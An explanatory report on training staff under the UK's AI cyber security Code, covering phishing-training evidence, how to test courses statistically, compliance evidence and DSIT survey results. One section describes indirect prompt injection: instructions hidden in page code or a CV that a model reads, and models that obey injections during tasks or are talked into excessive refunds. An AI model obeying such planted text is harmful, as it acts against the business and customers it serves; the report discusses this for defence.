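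The MITRE trial by Caputo and colleagues is more favourable. They randomly assigned 72 volunteers either to read slides or to spend five weeks practising on realistic messages, with feedback. The messages imitated attempts to get sensitive information under the pretext of professional networking. Over the following 12 months the researchers sent unannounced test messages, and the people who had practised were better at reporting the malicious ones. The trial was small, though, and its participants had volunteered for a study about networking safely. It also compared two kinds of training, so it didn't measure how much either improves on no training.

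Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg (2024) combined 69 studies of cyber security training in a meta-analysis. Training had a large effect on outcomes such as knowledge and attitudes, at 1.02 standard deviations. The effect on behaviour was 0.36, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.80, so the true effect could be zero. A quiz at the end of a course mostly measures knowledge, which training changes more than it changes behaviour. The last literature search was in August 2023, according to Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *The way forward for cybersecurity training programs*, so the meta-analysis does not include the San Diego results.

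### What carries over to attacks on AI systems

Employees will probably pay as little attention to AI security training as they do to phishing training. Someone who closes a phishing lesson after seven seconds is unlikely to study a page about data poisoning. The same gap between knowledge and behaviour may well appear too. In Li and colleagues' experiment, participants rated a medical task as the most dangerous but noticed only 7.3% of the attacks in it.

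Indirect prompt injection is harder for staff to recognise than phishing. A phishing email has to be seen by the person it is meant to fool, but an injected instruction targets the model, and the employee may see nothing. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari and Acharya, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and found about 15,300 injected instructions on 11,700 pages. Roughly 70% were in parts of the page's code that browsers do not display, and many of the rest were hidden by other means. Teaching staff to inspect web pages for suspicious text would therefore be a waste of time. Staff can do more by limiting what an AI tool has access to and by reporting results that make no sense.

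We can also learn very little about training developers from the phishing trials. Phishing training has to work on thousands of people, every time one of them receives a message. A developer decides once whether a chatbot can issue a refund of any size, a colleague can check the decision, and a good choice protects every customer. The same is true of a data custodian who rejects a dataset whose source can't be traced. The weak results are therefore a reason to doubt the half-hour session for all 400 staff, but not the developers' eight hours of training.

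### Better training or technical controls

Supporters of training can argue that the San Diego courses were poor, since most people skipped them and the only promising results came from interactive training that people finished. The MITRE volunteers had weeks of practice and feedback, which hardly any employers provide. Ho and colleagues accept that very different methods, such as live instructors, might do better, but they doubt that these would be affordable on a large scale. They also point out that Lain's team found no benefit from making training compulsory or rewarding people for it.

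The other reply is to spend the money on technical controls. Ho and colleagues suggest two that work even when someone clicks a phishing link: hardware security keys, and password managers that fill in a password only on the correct site.

AI systems have no fully reliable filter against prompt injection. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested sixteen models as detectors of malicious web pages, and even the highest-scoring one wrongly flagged about 14–15% of safe pages. Some models could recognise an injection when asked to look for it but obeyed the same injection while doing a task. *INFUSE* (2026) tested 19 models in over 41,000 attempted attacks and found that greater capability did not by itself make a model resistant. Buying a newer model therefore does not remove the need to limit what the system can do.

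For ordinary staff, the second reply is more convincing. If a chatbot can't issue a refund above £50, it matters much less whether a call-centre worker notices that someone has manipulated it. But a developer who has never heard of prompt injection is unlikely to build such limits, so getting the technical controls depends partly on training developers. The general session can stay short, with brief reminders during the year.

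### Testing a course with a comparison group

A firm that tests staff before and after a course cannot tell whether the course made the difference. The second test may simply have been easier, as the huge variation between the San Diego emails shows. A comparison group solves this problem, and nobody has to miss the training:

1. Choose a behaviour to measure, such as whether people report a planted chatbot error within a day.
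2. Randomly choose half the staff to take the course now. The others will take it in two months.
3. A month later, give both halves the same test on the same day.
4. Compare everyone in the first half with everyone in the second, including people who skipped the course. Leaving them out would favour the course, since those who attend may be more careful anyway.

Trained staff will pass on some of what they learn to the untrained half, which will make the course look less effective than it is. Assigning whole teams to one half or the other reduces this, but the test then needs more people. Staff should know that the firm runs tests and that the results will not affect their jobs, as UC San Diego Health assured its employees.

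The number of people needed depends on the size of the effect. Let p₁ be the failure rate without training and p₂ the rate with it. Each group then needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

people. The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5% when the course does nothing, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real (80% power). For a fall from 10% to 3%, the sum in square brackets is 0.09 + 0.0291 = 0.1191. Multiplying by 7.84 and dividing by 0.07² gives about 190.

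| Failure rate without training | Failure rate with training | People per group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 190 | 380 |
| 10% | 5% | 430 | 860 |
| 10% | 8.3% | 4,500 | 9,000 |

The last row shows a fall of 1.7 percentage points, the average difference in San Diego. A firm of 400 could not reliably detect a fall that small. With 200 people in each group, it would expect about 20 failures without training and 17 with it, and chance often produces a gap that big. The firm could detect only a large effect, such as training that prevented about seven failures in ten. If it found no significant difference, it could not conclude that the course had failed.

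The rise that a test can detect also depends on the starting rate. If only 9% of untrained staff notice a hijacked agent, close to the lowest figure that Li and colleagues found, two groups of 200 would be enough to detect a rise to about 19%. The rate would still have to double, but a course could more plausibly achieve that when nearly everyone misses the attack at first.

### Measures for a firm of 400

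Smaller exercises can show the firm what to fix, even where they cannot prove that the course works.

The number of reports staff make is hard to interpret, because a rise could mean that staff are more alert or that there are more attacks. A better measure is to plant a harmless error, such as a chatbot answer that quotes an absurd refund policy, in a test conversation that call-centre staff review, and record how many people report it and how long the first report takes. The time may matter more than the number, since one early report can alert everyone. The firm should also include some normal conversations to check that staff aren't simply reporting everything. Caputo and colleagues sent harmless messages for the same reason.

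**Flaws found in code review.** The 12 developers could each review a small program with ten planted flaws before the course and a different one afterwards. Half should start with program A and half with program B, in case one is harder. Counting flaws gives more information per person than a pass or fail, although 12 people is very few. If almost everyone misses the same flaw, such as a tool with more permissions than it needs, the course should spend longer on it. In real projects, the firm can track how many such flaws reviewers catch before release and how many turn up later. The number caught before release may well rise after training because reviewers have become better at finding them.

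As an exercise, the six operations staff could search logs for a simulated extraction campaign spread over several linked accounts. The three data custodians could check a batch of transactions containing some altered fraud labels. The security and risk staff could rehearse withdrawing the chatbot on a Friday evening, including finding out who has the authority and the password to switch it off. These groups are too small for statistics, so whoever runs an exercise should write down what each person missed and repeat the exercise with new material a few months later.

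## Checking compliance and measuring adoption

A firm can use exercises such as planted errors and simulated attacks to test whether its staff have learnt anything. A customer or auditor will usually want to know whether the firm has met each provision, and will mostly check this by looking at documents.

ETSI's implementation guide does not cover verification. In January 2026 techUK described TS 104 216, ETSI's specification for conformance assessment, as still in development, so anyone planning an assessment should first check ETSI's catalogue for a published version. Without an agreed method, assessors have to decide for themselves what is enough to show compliance. The suggestions below are judgements based on the wording of the provisions.

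### Evidence for each provision

| Provision of the Code | What to ask for | What it shows | How staff could still learn nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 AI security in the training programme, with regular reviews | Current and earlier versions of the material, with dates and reasons for changes | The material exists and someone has revised it | Someone only changed the date on the slides |
| 1.1.1 Training tailored to roles | A matrix of roles and topics, the material for several groups, completion records | The firm planned different training for different jobs | Every group got the same slides under a different title |
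| 1.2 All staff required to maintain awareness | The policy that sets the requirement, and proof that staff received it | The firm imposed the requirement | Nobody read the policy |
| 1.2.1 Updates through several channels (recommended) | Copies of one update from each channel, with dates and recipients | The firm sent the information | Staff deleted it |
| 1.2.2 Secure coding and system design for AI | Syllabus, exercises and completion records for everyone who builds AI systems | Developers took a relevant course | They clicked through it, or it was a general course with "AI" in the title |

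A recent date on the slides is weak evidence of a review, so it is better to check whether the course changed after an event that should have changed it. If the example firm of 400 let its chatbot issue refunds in March, the material for developers and call-centre staff should have changed at about the same time. If a version dated June still describes a chatbot that only looks up orders, nobody can have reviewed it properly. The assessor should also ask why the firm chose its review interval, since a reason such as the supplier sending a new version every January is not based on risk.

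To check tailoring, the assessor can choose half a dozen people and compare their jobs with the training they received. The sample is best drawn from the payroll and contractor list, because the training system will not include anyone the firm forgot to enrol. It should include someone who has recently changed roles, because a call-centre worker who became a fraud investigator, for example, may still have had only the call-centre session.

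Completion records show that someone reached the last page. Staff in the San Diego phishing trial often closed the training within seconds, so the time people spend on the course is also worth checking.

The assessor can ask a developer to open a recent change to an AI system and explain its security. A developer who can point to the code that limits refunds, and say what an attacker could do without it, offers better evidence than a certificate. However, provision 1.2.2 requires the organisation to *provide* training, so a firm with excellent but entirely self-taught developers would not meet it, while a firm that ran a poor course might.

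A firm can skip the bulletins in provision 1.2.1 and still claim to follow the Code, because the Code only recommends them. The firm must still meet 1.2, so the assessor should then ask how staff hear about new threats.

A firm could quite easily produce a full set of documents without teaching its staff anything. Suppose the firm buys a general e-learning course, changes its date every year and retitles it for each of five staff groups. It adds a sentence about AI threats to the staff handbook and posts a link in the newsletter and on the intranet. Its developers take a web security course with one page on prompt injection. The firm now has something to show for every provision, and an assessor who only checked that the documents existed would pass it.

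### Why awareness is the hardest to verify

Provision 1.2 says organisations shall *require* all staff to maintain awareness of the latest threats. Read literally, this only obliges organisations to impose a rule, and a line in the staff handbook would be enough. On a stricter reading, staff must actually be aware. No firm could prove that, because "all" covers everyone from directors to new starters, and "maintain" means they must stay aware as the threats change, while a quiz shows only what they knew when they took it.

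Interviews help, but a small sample leaves a lot of doubt. Suppose the assessor picks 20 of the firm's 400 staff at random and all 20 give good answers. If a share u of the staff were unaware, the chance of missing every one of them would be about (1 − u)²⁰. This is still 5% when u is 14%, so the assessor could miss more than 50 unaware people. Getting the same 5% chance when u is only 5% would take about 59 interviews, all with good answers.

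The provision is almost worthless if read literally and impossible to meet if read strictly. A reasonable compromise is to look for a written requirement, a supply of up-to-date information, and signs that the firm follows up when staff ignore it, such as reminders to those who missed an update. If no manager has ever had to chase anyone, the firm probably isn't enforcing the requirement.

Interview questions should be about what staff would do. For a call-centre worker, "What would you do if the chatbot offered a customer a refund that looked wrong?" is a better question than "What is prompt injection?", because someone who can't define the term may still report the problem quickly.

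Article 4 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers and deployers to do their best to ensure that staff who work with AI systems have sufficient AI literacy. This is broader than knowing how attackers target those systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing this requirement with a duty on itself and the member states to encourage AI literacy, so firms should check the current wording before relying on it.

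### Businesses that used AI in early 2024

The government has published two surveys that give some idea of how many businesses protect their AI systems. For DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Survey* (2024), IFF Research held telephone interviews with 350 businesses that used AI or planned to. The interviews ran from 10 January to 13 February 2024, a year before the final Code.

The survey's main finding on security was that 47% of the 239 businesses already using AI, or about 112, had no cyber security practices specifically for AI. Another 40% of these businesses had such practices and 13% did not know. The other 111 of the 350 businesses surveyed answered a separate question about their plans, and half of them expected to have AI-specific practices once they started using AI.

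The questionnaire, which DSIT published separately, had no question on whether staff learnt about attacks on AI systems. In the closest question, interviewers asked the 150 businesses that had or intended to have AI-specific practices what these were. Only 2%, or about three businesses, mentioned staff training, and they meant training in cyber security generally. This probably understates the amount of training, because interviewers did not read out possible answers and people may not have thought to mention it.

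More worryingly, 29% of the 150 could not say what their practices were or would be. IFF had asked to speak to the person responsible for cyber security at each business, though some of those it reached did not work in IT. The most common answer from the rest was "firewalls for AI", at 27%. An ordinary firewall does little against a hidden instruction in a CV that the business feeds into its model.

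Among businesses without AI-specific practices, and those not planning any, 14% had not considered the matter or did not know enough about it, 14% said they did not use AI for anything sensitive, and 10% said their general cyber security practices already covered AI. Some of that last group could be complying with provision 1.1, because DSIT wants AI security to be part of existing training. A question about AI-specific practices may therefore miss them.

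DSIT also warns that the results do not represent UK businesses as a whole, because IFF deliberately included extra medium and large businesses and did not weight the results. IFF completed interviews with only 3% of the businesses it called, although many of the others did not answer the phone or had no interest in AI. The participants were much more active on security than most businesses: 40% had tested their staff, for instance with mock phishing emails, compared with 19% in the government's general cyber security survey for 2023.

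### UK businesses in late 2025

DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) is more recent and more representative. The research company Ipsos surveyed 2,112 businesses and 1,085 charities between August and December 2025, when the Code had been available for at least six months. It weighted the answers to represent UK businesses, excluding sole traders, and UK registered charities.

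Of the businesses, 21% had adopted some AI tools, 4% were in the process of adopting them and 6% were actively considering it. Of this group (31% in total), 24% had specific cyber security practices to manage the risks of using AI, or roughly 7% of all businesses. The figures for charities were similar, with 25% using, adopting or considering AI and 27% of those having such practices.

A further 38% of the businesses in this group said in DSIT's questionnaire that they "may" introduce practices within 12 months. The report describes them as planning to do so, which is a much stronger commitment. Another 31% had no plans.

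Ipsos asked whether organisations had run any cyber security training or awareness sessions in the past 12 months for staff outside cyber security. Only 19% of businesses had, including 14% of those with fewer than 10 employees and 84% of those with 250 or more. Ipsos did not ask about AI security training.

These figures give a rough upper limit on compliance with Principle 1. A business that has trained none of its ordinary staff in a year can hardly claim to have AI security in its training programme or to keep all staff aware of the latest threats. About four in five businesses are in that position, though many of them have no AI systems to protect. Most large businesses, including firms the size of the example, already have training to which they could add AI security, but nobody knows how many have done so.

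Ipsos also conducted 44 longer interviews in October and November 2025. Organisations were generally worried about AI making phishing emails more convincing, a threat that falls outside Principle 1. An interviewee from a large travel business said "The government needs to establish a standard [AI] framework", at least eight months after DSIT published the Code. The interviewee may never have heard of the Code, or may have wanted binding regulation, since DSIT reports that some organisations were waiting for that before using AI.

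### Why the two surveys do not show a trend

The surveys differ too much to support the conclusion, from 40% in 2024 and 24% in 2025, that businesses had become less careful.

| | Early 2024 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who answered | 239 businesses already using or piloting AI | Businesses using, adopting or actively considering AI |
| Sample | Selected sectors, with extra medium and large businesses; unweighted | Nearly all private sectors; weighted to represent UK businesses |
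| What the practices were for | "explicitly regarding the AI technology you deploy" | "to manage the risks from the use of AI technology" |
| Had practices | 40% | 24% |
| Did not have them | 47% | 69%, including 38% that might introduce them within a year |

The difference in who answered could explain much of the gap. About a third of the 2025 group had not finished adopting AI, and a business still considering AI has little reason to have security practices for it. If all the businesses with practices were among the 21% that had already adopted AI, the rate for adopters would be 24 × 31 ÷ 21, or about 35%. The true rate for adopters is probably between 24% and 35%. The remaining gap could easily come from the 2024 sample, which had more large businesses and more interest in security.

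The 2025 wording is also broader. A business that forbids staff to paste customer records into ChatGPT could reasonably say it manages the risks of using AI, even if it has never considered data poisoning or prompt injection.

The 24% probably has a margin of sampling error of about four percentage points either way, based on the effective sample of 1,376 businesses that DSIT reports. In its *Compliance review of statistics from the Cyber Security Breaches Survey* (2026), the Office for Statistics Regulation called the statistics clear and insightful but found the information on uncertainty too complex, and wanted DSIT to state such margins more plainly. DSIT also warns that organisations may give answers that make them look good, so the true share with practices may be lower than 24%.

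### Measuring Principle 1 itself

Neither survey measures compliance with Principle 1, or even awareness of the Code, and support for the draft in the consultation does not show that organisations have adopted it. DSIT proposed monitoring uptake in its 2024 call for views, and the Breaches Survey would be an obvious place to do it. In 2025 DSIT added two other new codes, the Cyber Governance Code of Practice and the Software Security Code of Practice, to the list of government schemes the survey asks about, but left out the AI Code.

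Adding the AI Code to that list would help only a little. The Software Security Code was a few months old at the time of the survey, yet 22% of businesses said they had heard of it, compared with 17% for Cyber Essentials, a government certification scheme launched in 2014. Some respondents probably said yes because the name sounded familiar. Businesses that know about official guidance also often don't act on it. Among those that had heard of at least one government scheme or campaign, 46% had done nothing in response and only 7% mentioned staff training or communications.

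It would be more useful to ask businesses that have adopted AI whether their staff training in the past 12 months covered attacks on AI systems, with prompt injection and data poisoning named as examples. Businesses that answer yes could also report which groups of staff took part. The answers would not measure the quality of the training, but they would give the first direct estimate of how many businesses provide any.

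### Whether the Code should stay voluntary

*UK cyber survey criticised over AI threat blindness* (Salivio, 2026) reports that when the Breaches Survey came out, security specialists questioned whether the government and businesses were doing enough to match the scale of AI-driven threats. Their criticism is mainly about attackers who use AI, so a survey could satisfy them without covering attacks against AI systems.

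The survey gives some support to the case for compulsory rules. Cyber Essentials has been voluntary for most businesses for over a decade, and only 5% say they hold it. The share of businesses that did nothing after hearing about government guidance rose from 39% to 46% in a year. If the AI Code spreads at the same rate as Cyber Essentials, most businesses that use AI will still not follow it by the end of the decade.

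DSIT is concentrating on a global standard instead of regulation, so it is relying on customers to put pressure on suppliers. Some evidence suggests this can work. The share of large businesses with Cyber Essentials rose from 21% to 35% in a year, and the share that require it of at least some suppliers rose from 10% to 26%. Both figures come from small samples, but the interviews also support this view. One small technology business was looking into certification "purely because clients are asking for it", and a charity said that insurance would be prohibitively expensive without it.

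There is a good argument against making Principle 1 compulsory for now. An inspector enforcing provision 1.2 would mostly check whether firms had written a policy. Businesses that already train their staff well would have more paperwork, and the rest could comply by adding a sentence to the handbook and offering a course that staff ignore. A law would do more good if it required something an inspector can test, such as a limit on what a chatbot can do without human approval.

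Customers can be more demanding than an inspector, because they know what they are buying. A retailer that hires a company to run its refund chatbot can ask to see the developers' course, speak to one of the developers and try to talk the chatbot into an excessive refund. Few buyers make such checks at present. Only 15% of businesses overall, and 48% of large ones, have formally reviewed the cyber security risks from their immediate suppliers. A buyer can ask a supplier for a Cyber Essentials certificate, but to check Principle 1 they have to know which records to request and how to read them.
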